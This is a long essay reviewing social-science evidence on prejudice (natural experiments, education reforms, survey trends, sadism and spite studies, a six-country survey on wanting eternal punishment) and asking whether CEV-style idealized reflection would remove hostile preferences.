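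People sometimes resolve a conflict between their values and their behaviour by changing their values. Bruneau and colleagues cite two experiments that reminded people who favoured saving water of times they had wasted it. People responded by using less water in one experiment, but in the other they decided that water rationing was less important. In the 2017 trial of habit-breaking, the gap between how much bias the trained students expected to show and how much they thought right grew at first, but by the end of two weeks it had returned to its original size. The students had gone back to expecting less bias of themselves without lowering their standards, either because they had worked on it or because they compared themselves with other people and felt better.

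The order of the collective blame questions made the researchers' preferred answer by far the easiest way to be consistent. Participants had already said they blamed White people very little when they reached the question about Muslims, so they could avoid an inconsistency instead of having to resolve one. Asking about Muslims first would leave the choice more open, since people could then raise their blame of Christians to match. Bruneau and colleagues expect the exercise to work less well in that order, because people who have already stated their blame of Muslims may feel trapped and become defensive. But that order would be closer to the situation of people outside the experiment, who have held their opinions for years before they begin to reflect on them.

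The choice of comparison matters as much as the order. Suppose a campaigner against the refugees asks Martin whether a householder may decide who sleeps under his roof, and Martin says yes. The campaigner asks whether a village may decide who uses its hall, and Martin says yes again. The campaigner then asks whether a town may decide who lives in it. He has used Martin's own answers to lead him to the view that the refugees should leave, and Martin may feel that he worked it out for himself. Rokeach's method can likewise be used to promote values other than equality. Military researchers have used it on new infantry officers to try to make them value national security or physical fitness more.

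A person who reflected for long enough would presumably come across both kinds of comparison and have to decide which fitted the case. Martin might conclude that a town is not much like a house. These experiments can't show how often people would reach that conclusion, because the researchers chose which conflict to present in each one.

Grube's result suggests that the experimenter does not fully control the direction of change either. Both of his groups heard the same case for equality, and only the students whose self-image already favoured it moved towards it. So reflection may take people towards whatever they already admire. That often included equality for American students in 1976, but a militia recruit who is ashamed of pitying prisoners would admire toughness. On Grube's theory, confronting him with the conflict between his pity and his loyalty should make him more willing to join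 in the beatings.

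## Natural experiments and long-term records of prejudice

Extrapolating people's values would mean predicting how those values would change over many years, but very few experiments on prejudice follow anyone for more than a year. A war, a court order or an accident of migration sometimes exposes one set of people to an outgroup for years but not a similar set. Researchers can then run what is called a natural experiment, comparing the two sets decades later using records of how people voted or gave to charity.

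Natural experiments usually can't isolate what caused a change in prejudice. Suppose a new railway brings refugees to one town and not to the next, and twenty years later the first town is more tolerant. Friendships with refugees may explain the difference, but so may the jobs the railway brought, or the fact that refugees can now vote, which has led councillors to stop attacking them. Researchers also have to judge whether exposure to the other group was close enough to random, and they seldom preregister these studies. Lowe left natural experiments out of his meta-analysis for these last two reasons.

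### Decades of living near Arab Muslims

Migrants may settle where people already welcome them, so a tolerant county with many migrants is weak evidence that living near migrants reduces prejudice. In *The Immigrant Next Door*, Bursztyn, Chaney and colleagues (2024) worked around this by predicting the size of each US county's Arab population from the timing of migration from Arab countries and which counties were attracting migrants in general at the time. If many Syrians had arrived in a decade when most newcomers were heading for Michigan, the state would have gained a large Syrian community whatever its residents thought of Syrians.

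White, non-Muslim residents were warmer towards Arab Muslims where the predicted population was larger. A population nearly three times the size raised warmth by 0.14σ, or about 3 points on the thermometer used earlier, and reduced implicit bias by 0.08σ. Residents were also more likely to have an Arab Muslim friend, neighbour or colleague. They knew more about Islam, associated it less with violence, and gave less support to Donald Trump's proposed "Muslim Ban".

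These effects are not much larger than the 0.08σ that Lowe found for arranged contact, which typically lasted an hour. But many people in a county with a large Arab population never get to know any Arab residents, so the effect on those who do could be much larger than the average.

The result depends heavily on the method. Comparing counties directly, without the predictions, gives a gain in warmth of only 0.04σ for the same difference in population. Bursztyn and colleagues also found that counties with larger predicted Arab populations were somewhat more rural and poorer, but adjusting for this did not remove the effect.

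The effects on residents' personal beliefs were stronger than those on measures of social norms against Islamophobia, which suggests that their private feelings changed, and not only their sense of what was respectable to say. The goodwill did not extend to minorities who were neither Arab nor Muslim.

Records of donations to 44 countries, many of them after disasters, show a similar pattern. White Americans gave more to a country when more people in their county had ancestors from there. The effect depended on the size of the whole community with that ancestry, and having more residents born abroad made no additional difference. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that these communities had been there longer, or that people born in the United States were better at connecting their neighbours with the ancestral country. If either explanation is right, a short experiment with recent arrivals would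 be a poor guide to what happens over several generations.

### Neighbours and classmates in the United States

The longest follow-up begins with the 1940 US census. Census workers went from door to door, so households listed consecutively were usually neighbors. In *Childhood cross-ethnic exposure predicts political behavior seven decades later*, Brown, Enos and colleagues (2021) used the listing order to find out which white boys had a Black family next door, then linked the boys to modern voter records in three states.

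In 2005 or 2009, men who had lived next to a Black family as boys were 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points more likely to be registered Democrats, depending on how closely matched the areas were. In 2017 the difference was 2.8 to 5.3 points. It remained when boys from the same few blocks were compared. Within the same district, a Black family two doors away made no clear difference, which fits the idea that personal contact mattered. But families were not randomly assigned to their homes, and parents willing to live next to a Black family may have raised more liberal sons. Adjusting for the political leaning of the father's occupation barely changed the result, but occupation is a rough guide to a parent's views.

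Party registration is also a rough measure of prejudice, because people pick up party loyalties from those around them. In *The Effect of Childhood Environment on Political Behavior*, Brown, Cantoni and colleagues compared young Americans who moved between the same two counties at different ages, and found that those who spent longer in the new county were more influenced by its politics. So a boy with a Black neighbour might become a Democrat for reasons unrelated to how he felt about Black people.

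Something like this seems to have happened in Louisville, Kentucky. In 1975 a federal court ordered the area's schools to integrate, and the school district used the first letter of white students' surnames to decide which of them to bus to formerly Black schools. In the class of 1977, for example, it assigned students whose surnames began with A, B, F or Q. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Tuttle (2025) found in *A Different World* that more than forty years later, white men the district had assigned to be bused were about 3 percentage points more likely to be registered Democrats.

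In a survey of more than 500 former students, however, busing had no detectable effect on racial prejudice. It did substantially weaken the belief that people get what they deserve, by 0.4σ. Bused students remembered more poverty at school and had made more poor friends. "I realized that the people in these areas were just like me," one wrote, except that they lacked the same resources.

All the schools became racially mixed, including those the other white students attended, so Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of attending an inner-city school, not of having Black classmates. Their result therefore leaves open whether integration reduced prejudice. It shows that exposure to an outgroup's neighbourhood can change someone's politics for life without visibly changing how they feel about the outgroup.

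Studies of integration disagree. *The impact of school desegregation on White individuals' racial attitudes and politics* (Chin, 2025) found that court-ordered desegregation made white Southerners less conservative as adults but had no such effect elsewhere. White people's racial attitudes also improved only in the South, and only in some versions of the analysis. An earlier draft suggested that integration had not improved racial attitudes at all, according to FutureEd's *The Impact of School Desegregation on White Attitudes and Politics*.

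Starting in the 1990s, courts released school districts from their desegregation orders, and many schools became less racially mixed again. *Resegregated Schools, Racial Attitudes, and Long-Run Partisanship* reports that white students' racial attitudes became more favourable as integration ended. One might expect the opposite if integration had reduced prejudice.

| Study | Who had more exposure | Political outcome | Attitude towards the group |
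|---|---|---|---|
| Bursztyn and colleagues | White residents of counties with more people of Arab ancestry | Fewer votes for Trump in 2016 | Warmer, with less implicit bias |
| Brown and colleagues | White boys with a Black family next door in 1940 | More Democrats | Not measured |
| Kaplan and colleagues | White students assigned to inner-city schools | More Democrats | No detectable change |
| Chin | White students whose schools desegregated | Less conservative, in the South only | Better in the South, but not consistently |

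### Arrivals that increased hostility

In 2015 and early 2016, hundreds of thousands of refugees crossed from Turkey to the Greek islands. The nearest islands received more than five arrivals for each resident, while similar islands slightly farther out received almost none. For *Does Exposure to the Refugee Crisis Make Natives More Hostile?*, Hangartner, Dinas and colleagues (2019) surveyed residents in early 2017, about a year after the arrivals had almost stopped.

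On the exposed islands, hostility to asylum seekers and immigrants was about 0.25 standard deviations higher, and hostility to Muslims about 0.17 higher. Residents were more likely to want refugees' children kept out of school, and less willing to give money to the UN refugee agency or sign a petition for better refugee housing. The increase was about the same on the political left and right.

Most refugees left within a day, so they were not competing with residents for jobs or council flats, and residents had no time to get to know them. Hangartner and colleagues attribute the hostility to disorder, as local authorities struggled to provide medical care and collect the rubbish. Islanders who blamed the refugees for this might think differently if they considered how badly the government had prepared, but they had a year of calm to do so, and on average they were still hostile afterwards.

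Brief and sustained contact can have opposite effects. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Andreas Steinmayr's 2021 finding that brief exposure to refugees raised the far-right vote, while sustained contact lowered it. They also cite an Indonesian programme that resettled people from different ethnic groups together. The programme increased integration in communities with many small groups but reduced it in those with a few large groups. Each large group may have had a realistic chance of dominating the others, and friendliness between individuals would not remove the incentive to try.

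Hostility on the islands did not spread to the country as a whole, or at least did not last there. Sambanis and di Bonifacio, in *Long-term effects of the refugee crisis on Greek public opinion regarding immigration*, found no significant lasting harm to national opinion on immigration. Attitudes had improved slightly since a low point that came during Greece's debt crisis, before most of the refugees arrived.

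### Does education reduce prejudice?

Education is the closest everyday equivalent of Yudkowsky's first two clauses, knowing more and thinking better. Dražanová (2025), in *More Educated, More Pro-Immigration?*, analysed surveys of more than 360,000 people in 27 European countries and found that people with more education viewed immigration more favourably. The difference was especially large between people with secondary schooling and those with a university education. But people who stay in education tend to differ in family background and cognitive ability, so they might have been more tolerant even without the extra schooling.

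Changes in the school leaving age help with this problem. When a government raises it, some pupils who would have left must stay, while slightly older pupils were free to leave. *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes* (Cavaille and Marshall, 2018) used six such reforms in five western European countries. Among pupils the law kept in school, an extra year substantially reduced later opposition to immigration and sympathy for far-right parties. *Wish You Were Here?* (2015) also found, across European reforms, that education improved attitudes towards immigrants. *Does Education Affect Attitudes Towards Immigration?* (2018) found that an extra year of school in West Germany made people about 6 percentage points less likely to be very concerned about immigration.

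Norway's reform was larger, adding two years of compulsory schooling, yet Finseraas, Skorge and Strøm (2018) found no significant difference between people schooled under the old and new systems. Such a comparison can miss a real effect, because many pupils would have stayed on anyway. If a reform kept a fifth of pupils in school for longer and made them 6 points less worried about immigration, average worry across the age group would fall by only about 1 point. Finseraas and colleagues suggest that education may matter more at other levels, which would include university. Dražanová cites other studies that found no clear effect or only a small one.

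Even the positive results don't show that better thinking was responsible. An extra year of school might teach Martin to check a crime statistic. It might also get him a more secure job, so that he no longer fears competition from refugees, or teach him which opinions educated people disapprove of. Any of these would make his survey answers more tolerant, but only learning to check the statistic is much like reflection, and the effect of the secure job could disappear if he lost it.

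Dražanová's results suggest that circumstances and existing values both matter. University graduates who struggled to live on their income were less favourable to immigration than those who did not. Education was also more strongly linked to tolerance among people who trusted others or cared a lot about others' welfare. If that link is causal, education increases tolerance most in people whose values already favour it, and Dale would be among those it helped least. Self-confrontation worked in much the same way in Grube's experiment with students.

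### Which prejudices have declined

The largest record of changing attitudes comes from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take the Implicit Association Test and answer questions about their feelings. In 2022, Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed 7.1 million tests that Americans took there between 2007 and 2020. Reported bias fell for all six characteristics they studied, by 22% (age) to 98% (race). Implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality, 26% for race and 25% for skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability or body weight.

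The 98% figure means that the average volunteer reported almost no preference between white and Black people, not that 98% of prejudiced people had reformed. In that average, someone who prefers Black people cancels out someone who prefers white people. The volunteers had chosen to visit a website about bias, or a teacher or employer had sent them there.

Implicit bias fell mainly for groups that had prominent campaigns for equal treatment. If people were becoming fairer in general, we would expect it to fall for every group, so people may have learned about particular groups one at a time. But self-reported bias did fall for every group, and it's unclear which measure is closer to what people would think on reflection.

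Some of the progress has since reversed. In Gallup's polls, Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, although overall support fell only slightly, to 68%. By contrast, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, after rising for several years. In Europe, Sambanis and di Bonifacio describe a slight improvement in attitudes to immigrants since 2015 and argue that the common belief in growing hostility is mistaken.

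These questions are mostly about policy, so the swings on immigration may reflect events at the border more than feelings about immigrants. But an AI that measured people's wishes in 2024 and again in 2025 would have found quite different majorities, and it would need some way to work out which was closer to people's considered view.

### Changing minds and changing generations

A society can become more tolerant without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose a town has four generations of equal size, and 60% of the oldest are hostile to refugees. Over twenty years, the oldest generation dies, a new one grows up of whom 20% are hostile, and nobody else's views change. The share of residents who are hostile falls by 10 percentage points ((60% − 20%) ÷ 4).

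To separate the two processes, researchers follow people born in the same years through successive surveys. If their answers stay the same while the national average moves, the change comes from new generations replacing older ones. Dawn Baunach did this for American attitudes to same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010, and found that most of the change came from people revising their views. Gallup's recent swings must also come mostly from people changing their minds, or from changes in who calls themselves a Republican, because too few people die and come of age in one to three years to produce them.

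The cause of the decline matters for CEV because CEV starts from the people who are alive when the AI runs it. If hatred declined because haters changed their minds, the record is evidence about what Dale might come to want. If they died and their grandchildren grew up differently, it is good evidence about Dale's grandchildren but very weak evidence about Dale. Yudkowsky's fourth clause lets people grow up farther together, but it does not replace them with people who had a different childhood.

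The long-term studies mostly concern early life. Brown and colleagues traced a difference in old men's politics to who lived next door when most of them were under ten, and Kaplan and colleagues traced a political difference to high school. If early experience has such lasting effects, the values people bring to reflection may be hard to change. Baunach's result is a counterexample, since millions of adults changed their minds about a question on which many had strong moral and religious convictions.

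### Is the decline moral growth?

Yudkowsky's hope of extrapolating past moral progress has the most support if people became more tolerant because they considered the arguments for tolerance and found them convincing. Opponents of slavery and segregation did make arguments, many of which persuaded people who had nothing to gain. Bursztyn and colleagues also found changes in private feeling, which suggests that people weren't only being polite.

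A less flattering explanation is that tolerance became easier or more advantageous. Laws punished discrimination, and politicians needed the votes of people they had once ignored. As people grew richer and safer, they had less reason to fear competitors. Most people then adopted the opinions of those around them, as they had when those opinions were hostile. If so, the improvement would last only as long as the conditions that produced it.

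Bosnia's Muslims, Serbs and Croats lived in the same towns and often married each other. In a survey from 1989 and 1990, the sociologists Randy Hodson, Duško Sekulić and Garth Massey found Bosnia to be the most tolerant republic in Yugoslavia. War began in 1992, and in July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys from the town of Srebrenica.

The communist government had promoted unity between Yugoslavia's peoples and punished nationalist agitation, so some people in that survey may have expressed tolerance out of obedience. When the state broke up, each group had reason to fear being a minority in a country that another group controlled, and nationalist politicians gained by encouraging the fear. Decades of friendship and intermarriage did not prevent the massacres. But many Bosnians protected neighbours from other groups, and armed men can destroy a mixed town even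 if most of its residents don't want them to. The massacres therefore don't show how many tolerant people came to hate other groups.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the earlier tolerance was shallow. People in a war are frightened and surrounded by propaganda, so by Yudkowsky's standards they are in a poor position to work out what they really want. He could reasonably say that Bosnians' views in 1989 were closer to their volition than their views in 1993. A nationalist would answer that peace had made people naive, and that the war taught them something true about their neighbours.

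Better information could settle part of that argument, such as whether the neighbours had really been planning an attack, but not how much weight to give to what someone felt in safety versus under threat. If we assumed lasting safety, the extrapolated values would probably include much less hatred than if we allowed for scarcity and war, and the historical record doesn't show which of these two extrapolations should count as reflection.

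## Surveys of who endorses hostility

Yudkowsky's third clause, about the people we wish we were, can remove hostility only from those who would like to lose it. Surveys can estimate how many people now disapprove of their own hostility and how many approve of it, but not what they would want after long reflection.

### Why people avoid prejudice

In 1998, Ashby Plant and Patricia Devine published two short scales that measure why people try not to be prejudiced towards Black people. The internal scale covers personal beliefs, such as whether being unprejudiced is important to one's self-concept. The external scale covers fear of disapproval, such as whether one hides negative thoughts to avoid a bad reaction. Scores on the two are almost unrelated, so a person may have both motives, one or neither. *Slovak Version of Internal and External Motivation to Respond without Prejudice Scale* (2021)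 found the same in Slovakia. In *Internal and external motivation to respond without prejudice*, Bamberg and Verkuyten (2022) found four subgroups with different combinations of motives in large national samples from Germany and the Netherlands.

If Ruth has the internal motive, she would probably be glad to lose her coldness towards the refugees. Someone with only the external motive wants to avoid getting caught, and might instead ask an AI for help hiding their coldness. When Plant and Devine asked people how far they agreed with stereotypes of Black people, those with only the external motive agreed more in private than in public.

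The students in the habit-breaking trial scored highly on internal motivation, but American students are probably among the people most likely to do so. Ratcliff (2006) found that women had more internal motivation than men, which partly explained why women expressed less prejudice towards gay men.

People may also exaggerate their internal motivation, since sincere tolerance is more respectable than fear of getting caught. Since 1971, psychologists have sometimes attached participants to an impressive-looking machine and told them, falsely, that it detects their true feelings. In an early experiment, White Americans described Black people less favourably when attached to the machine. *The bogus pipeline* (2020), from Devine's laboratory, argues that newer theories of motivation may help explain such answers. Some participants may stop pretending, while others may sincerely oppose prejudice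 but worry that they are biased without knowing it, and so report more prejudice than they feel.

White and Crandall (2022) distinguish "genuine prejudice", the negative feeling a person has before trying to manage it, from attempts to suppress it. They argue that someone with a strong internal motive can still have the feeling, as Yudkowsky's original Fred does. The third clause would work best on people like this.

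### Which prejudices people consider acceptable

A person who wants to be fair to one group may be comfortable disliking another. In 2002, Christian Crandall, Amy Eshleman and Laurie O'Brien asked some participants how they felt about 105 groups, and others how acceptable it was to feel negatively about each. The two sets of ratings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96. People disliked rapists and drunk drivers and thought that was acceptable, while few disliked blind people or thought it acceptable to do so.

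This correlation compares averages for whole groups of people, so it doesn't mean that each person's prejudices follow the norm. One person could dislike refugees in a town where nearly everyone else thinks that is wrong, and the correlation would hardly change. The correlation also doesn't show whether people adopt the prejudices they see as acceptable or call their existing prejudices acceptable.

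Crandall and colleagues favoured the first explanation, and showed in further experiments that changing the apparent norm could change what people expressed. They also suspected that Plant and Devine's scales measure concern about a group's norms more than personal commitment to reducing prejudice. If they are right, many people who wish to be less prejudiced really wish to fit in with people they admire. An AI that granted this wish to a student at a liberal university might make him more tolerant, but granting it to the militia recruit might make him more like the rest of his unit.

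Norms can also change quickly. After the 2016 US election, people thought prejudice against groups Donald Trump had attacked in his campaign had become more acceptable, yet both Trump and Clinton voters reported less prejudice of their own. *Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) repeated the research with 128 groups. Norms and attitudes were mostly stable, but prejudice again became more acceptable against the groups Trump had spoken about most negatively. This time, people also reported more prejudice of their own against those groups (Dolan, 2026, *Donald Trump's 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice*).

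Some of this may reflect a change in what people will admit. The American Economic Association's *Mainstreaming the extreme* (2020) describes an online experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin with 1,600 people. Before the 2016 election, participants were less willing to support an anti-immigration organization if others might find out. Trump's victory removed much of that reluctance. An AI that relied on what people said openly would have concluded that xenophobia had increased, even though some people had only stopped hiding it.

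### Are better thinkers less hostile?

If thinking better reduced hatred, we might expect people who already think well to hate less. Early research seemed to support this. Across 23 studies with about 27,000 participants, the average correlation between cognitive ability and prejudice was -0.19. Someone one standard deviation above average in ability would be about 4 points warmer on the thermometer used earlier (0.19 × 21.2). Gordon Hodson and Michael Busseri reported in 2012 that less intelligent British children were more likely to hold racist views as adults, largely because they were more likely to become conservative.

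Most of this research measured prejudice against groups such as ethnic minorities. *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2016) covered a wider range of groups, using a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. It found the usual pattern, with less able participants more prejudiced, for groups that people see as liberal or unconventional and for groups whose members have little choice about belonging. More able participants were more prejudiced against groups that people see as conservative, conventional or chosen. PsyPost gives Christians, the military and big business as examples. Overall, people of high and low ability were about equally biased, but against different groups.

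The choice of groups matters, because disliking big business is often an objection to what companies do and seldom involves wanting anyone's children to go hungry. But the result counts against the idea that cognitive ability makes people warmer towards everyone. Brandt acknowledges in an interview with Medical Xpress (2016) that the measure of ability was essentially a vocabulary test and that the findings needed replication.

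Later research has tested cognitive reflection, the habit of stopping to check an answer that comes easily. In a typical test question, a bat and ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. *Cognitive Style and Political Animosity* (2024) cites a 2020 finding that people who do worse on such tests are more negative about low-status groups, which extends the older result to something closer to reflection. But it doesn't test the other half of Brandt and Crawford's result, that able people dislike other groups more.

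Intelligent people's tolerance may also be partly learned. In a 2016 paper described by The Journalist's Resource, Geoffrey Wodtke found that white Americans with greater verbal ability expressed less prejudice against Black people and more support for racial equality in principle, but were no more likely to support policies meant to achieve it. He also found that the link between ability and tolerance had emerged only gradually over the decades. If clear thinking led directly to tolerance, the link should have been there all along. Perhaps intelligent people were just quicker to learn that open prejudice had become disreputable.

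These studies compared different people, who also differed in their schooling, jobs and friends. None of the studies made anyone a better thinker. If Dale became cleverer tomorrow, he would still have the same friends, and he might use his new ability to defend what they already believe.

### Sadism and paying to harm others

Prejudice scales rarely measure whether people want others to suffer. Research on everyday sadism, the enjoyment of cruelty by people who are neither criminals nor patients, comes closer to measuring this. In 2013, Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus offered 71 students a choice of unpleasant jobs. About 27% chose to drop live bugs into a grinder, not knowing it was rigged to leave the bugs unharmed. Students who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose this job, though some students may have chosen it only to avoid the alternatives,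 which included cleaning toilets. In a second experiment, only students high in sadism were willing to do a boring task to earn the chance to blast an innocent stranger with noise.

These experiments show that some ordinary people will make an effort to be cruel, but a few dozen students aren't enough to estimate how common such people are. The victims also didn't belong to any particular outgroup.

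Economists measure spite by letting people give up their own money to destroy someone else's. Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann found in 2011 that about 11% of participants did this when the victim would know it was deliberate, and about 26% did when the victim might blame bad luck. Even honest survey answers might therefore understate how spitefully people act when nobody can trace the harm to them.

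In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv gave members of two groups a choice of two funds to separate loyalty from hatred. Both funds helped the contributor's own group, but one also harmed the other group. Participants gave almost exclusively to the harmless fund. The groups existed only for the experiment, so participants had no reason to hate the other group. Ori Weisel and Robert Böhm later studied real football fans and party supporters, and found that people were still generally reluctant to harm their rivals, except when they objected to the other group on moral grounds.

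This reluctance can be fragile. In 2018, Michal Bauer and colleagues let Slovak adolescents pay to reduce the earnings of either a Roma person or someone from their own ethnic group. The adolescents did not discriminate when their peers behaved peacefully, but they were more than twice as likely to follow destructive peers if the victim was Roma. A survey of isolated individuals could miss this hostility entirely. An extrapolation that let these adolescents grow up together could bring it out if the first to act were destructive.

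### Who would create a hell?

The most direct evidence about extreme hostile preferences comes from a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an early 2026 essay about dogmatic and violent belief systems. The questions included whether people should create hell if it didn't exist, whether participants wanted a system that would make people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and whether they would create such a system themselves.

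The researchers counted people only if they agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long such punishment should last, and said at least 1% of humanity deserved it. They also excluded nearly two-thirds of the sample for failing attention checks, giving impossible answers or admitting to dishonesty, which left 1,084 people.

| Participants who agreed and gave consistent answers | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
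|---|---|---|
| People should create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want a system of eternal punishment | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures are much higher than you would expect from Habryka's guess that sadists are extremely rare, but wanting wrongdoers to suffer forever isn't the same as sadism. Support for creating hell correlated at only 0.25 with a sadism scale, and somewhat more strongly with endorsing statements typical of fanaticism, such as that some sources of knowledge are always right. Many of these people may think of themselves as just rather than cruel.

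This hostility isn't necessarily hatred of an outgroup either. Among 197 students in *How Belief In Pure Evil Relates to Perceptions and Punishment* (Webster, 2026), those who believed more strongly in pure evil wanted a mass shooter punished more severely, whether the shooter was Christian or Muslim. But "evil" can include a lot of people. A quarter of the participants in the six-country survey thought that at least 7% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. That is more than 500 million people, so they can't have been thinking only of murderers and tyrants.

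Religion makes the answers harder to interpret. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* reports that most American adults believe in a literal hell. Someone who agrees that people should create hell may mean only that God's punishments are just, and might be appalled by an actual attempt to build one. Others may want hell to exist to deter crime, but hope that no one is sent there.

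### Careless and dishonest answers

Careless answers distort estimates of small groups much more than estimates of large ones. Suppose that 2% of people want an outgroup to suffer, and that 5% of everyone else chooses that answer by mistake. The survey result will be about 7% (2% + 0.05 × 98%), and about seven in ten of the people counted will have chosen the answer by mistake. Mistakes in the other direction can't cancel this out, because the people who could make them are only 2% of the sample. Careless answers may help explain why 4% of Americans said in a 2013 poll that shape-shifting lizard people control the world.

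In earlier surveys, the median estimate of Americans' support for partisan violence was 18.5%. In 2022, Sean Westwood and colleagues asked more specific questions and accounted for inattentive participants, and their median estimate was 2.9%. Inattention had also inflated the correlations between support for violence and other traits about fourfold, so even the modest link between sadism and wanting hell may be partly an artefact.

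Only about 4% of people who clicked randomly in the hell survey would meet all the conditions, well below the 11% to 25% in the table. They would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "forever", and would nearly always put the deserving share of humanity at 1% or more. But "forever" was the last option on its list, so someone who always chose the last option could meet all the conditions.

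The filters also changed the answers a great deal. Among all Chinese participants, a quarter said that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. After the exclusions, the corresponding figure was 10%. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants passed the checks. Of those, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% also thought that at least 1% of people deserved it. The differences between countries may therefore reflect recruitment, translation and attention as much as values.

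Social pressure works in the opposite direction, since some people who want others to suffer won't admit it. List experiments let people hide such answers by reporting only the total number of statements they agree with, but they are too imprecise to find small groups. If 1,000 people take part and their totals have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a group of 2% from one of 10%.

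The essay's broader estimate, that 500 million to 1 billion people (6% to 12% of humanity) are ideological fanatics, has the same weaknesses. It is based mainly on how many people tell pollsters that violence for a cause can be justified. Much of the data is 10 to 20 years old, and Westwood's results suggest that vague questions about violence can overstate support several times over. Even if the lower figure were ten times too high, there would still be 50 million fanatics.

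### Endorsement before and after reflection

A survey respondent who says he wants his enemies to suffer may not approve of that desire. The essay quotes the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who describes a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler but is adamant that he would never want to act on it. If Sapolsky answered a question about Hitler's punishment while absorbed in this fantasy, a researcher would count him among people who want extreme retribution, even though Sapolsky resembles the original Fred more than Dale.

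Few surveys have measured whether people wish they hated less. The essay reports an impression that many people with sadistic or callous traits are aware of them and would like to be different, whereas fanatics more often approve of their own hostility. If so, the third clause may remove sadism more easily than righteous hatred, even though sadism sounds worse.

Some people may also object to the reflection itself. The essay cites research in which around 20% of people in Western countries leaned towards rejecting the idea that beliefs should respond to contrary evidence. In the World Values Survey, over half of Iranians and over 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Most of these people may not hate anyone, and some may follow a faith that teaches them to love their enemies. But if a person's faith requires him to hate, and he considers doubting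 that faith a sin, his present wishes give an AI little permission to correct his views.

A better survey would identify people who consistently want others to suffer and ask whether they would give up that wish if they safely could. Their answers would bear directly on the third clause. They would be weaker evidence about the first two, since people who refuse to give up a hatred today may be refusing because of a belief they would lose if they knew more.

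## How far the findings carry over to idealized reflection

A sceptic about value extrapolation could turn the research on prejudice into an argument with four premises:

1. The interventions that researchers have tested resemble parts of idealized reflection.
2. Their effects on prejudice are small, short-lived or narrow.
3. A much larger dose of the same things would not work much better.
4. Hostile preferences respond about as much as the milder prejudice that researchers measure.

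If all four are true, idealized reflection would leave a lot of hostility in place. The second has the most evidence, and the other three depend partly on assumptions about a process that nobody has observed.

### What the interventions resemble

Deliberative polls most closely resemble idealized reflection, because their purpose is to show what people would think after proper consideration. But *DeliberationBench* (2026), which proposes a way to judge how chatbots influence people's views, notes that deliberation reduces polarization on complex policy questions, not on symbolic ones that are mostly about identity. Dale's hatred of refugees probably has more to do with identity than with policy.

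The table matches each of CEV's clauses to the nearest kind of evidence.

| Clause | Nearest evidence | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Corrections of false beliefs, and stories about an outgroup member's life | People hear a few facts that somebody chose for them, and may doubt or forget them |
| Thought faster | School reforms, and exercises that expose an inconsistency | School also changes people's jobs and friends, and the exercises point to one inconsistency among many |
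| Were more the people we wished we were | Habit-breaking training and value self-confrontation | Most participants were students, and many already disliked prejudice |
| Had grown up farther together | Contact, deliberative polls and childhood neighbours | Contact is usually brief, and nobody can randomly assign a lifetime of shared experience |

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, points out that the first two clauses presuppose accuracy and competence, which people can check against the outside world. Researchers can check whether Martin now knows the true burglary figures before they measure how this affected his hostility. They have no such check for the other two clauses. If Ruth leaves a training session feeling warmer towards refugees, no outside fact shows whether she has become more like the person she wished to be or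 just more like her trainer.

Experiments also tend to test the clauses one at a time, while CEV applies them together. Martin might need both accurate burglary figures and a lesson in noticing his own excuses before he changed his mind. So the interventions combined could do more than the sum of their separate effects, even if each does little alone.

### What fading and persistence mean

Most of the measured effects are small, but there are exceptions. The questions about collective blame had a very large effect on blame, and a weekend of deliberation raised rival partisans' ratings of each other by more than 10 points on the feeling thermometer. The evidence that effects fade is harder to interpret, because people can lose a new attitude for several reasons.

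When men in the Norwegian army shared rooms with women, they became more egalitarian about gender, but the change had disappeared six months later. The men may have forgotten what they learned, in which case an idealized person with a perfect memory would have kept the change. They may have expressed the new views only to be polite to their roommates, in which case their values never changed. Or they may have gone back to friends who held the old views and gradually come to agree with them again.

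The last explanation would be fairly good news for value extrapolation, because an AI could extrapolate people in surroundings that supported the change. But surroundings can also keep people hostile, so whoever chose the surroundings would decide much of the outcome. Lowe suggests randomizing contact among whole groups instead of individuals, which would help test this explanation. If improved attitudes lasted longer when a participant's friends had also taken part, they probably faded in other participants because those people returned to their old company.

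A change in attitude can also last without the person endorsing it on reflection, just as many people keep a childhood accent they never chose. The Greek islanders were still more hostile a year after the refugees had stopped arriving, but we would not call that their considered view just because it lasted. The political differences associated with having had Black neighbours as a boy lasted about seventy years, and they may be no more considered. A researcher could test for endorsement by telling participants what had changed their attitude and asking whether they wanted to keep the change.

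### An hour of contact and centuries of thought

The premise about dose is the easiest to attack. The median amount of contact in Lowe's sample was one hour, whereas an AI might extrapolate five centuries of informed thought, or about 4.4 million hours. A beginner can say very little after an hour of French, but that doesn't show that ten years of French would get them no further.

The contact experiments provide a partial reply because they ranged from a few minutes on a doorstep to more than 1,000 hours in the Norwegian barracks, and Lowe found that the length of contact did not predict the size of the effect. Suppose each doubling of the time adds the same amount to the effect. Going from one hour to 1,000 hours takes about ten doublings, and going from there to five centuries takes about twelve more. If the first ten add almost nothing, the next twelve should not add much either.

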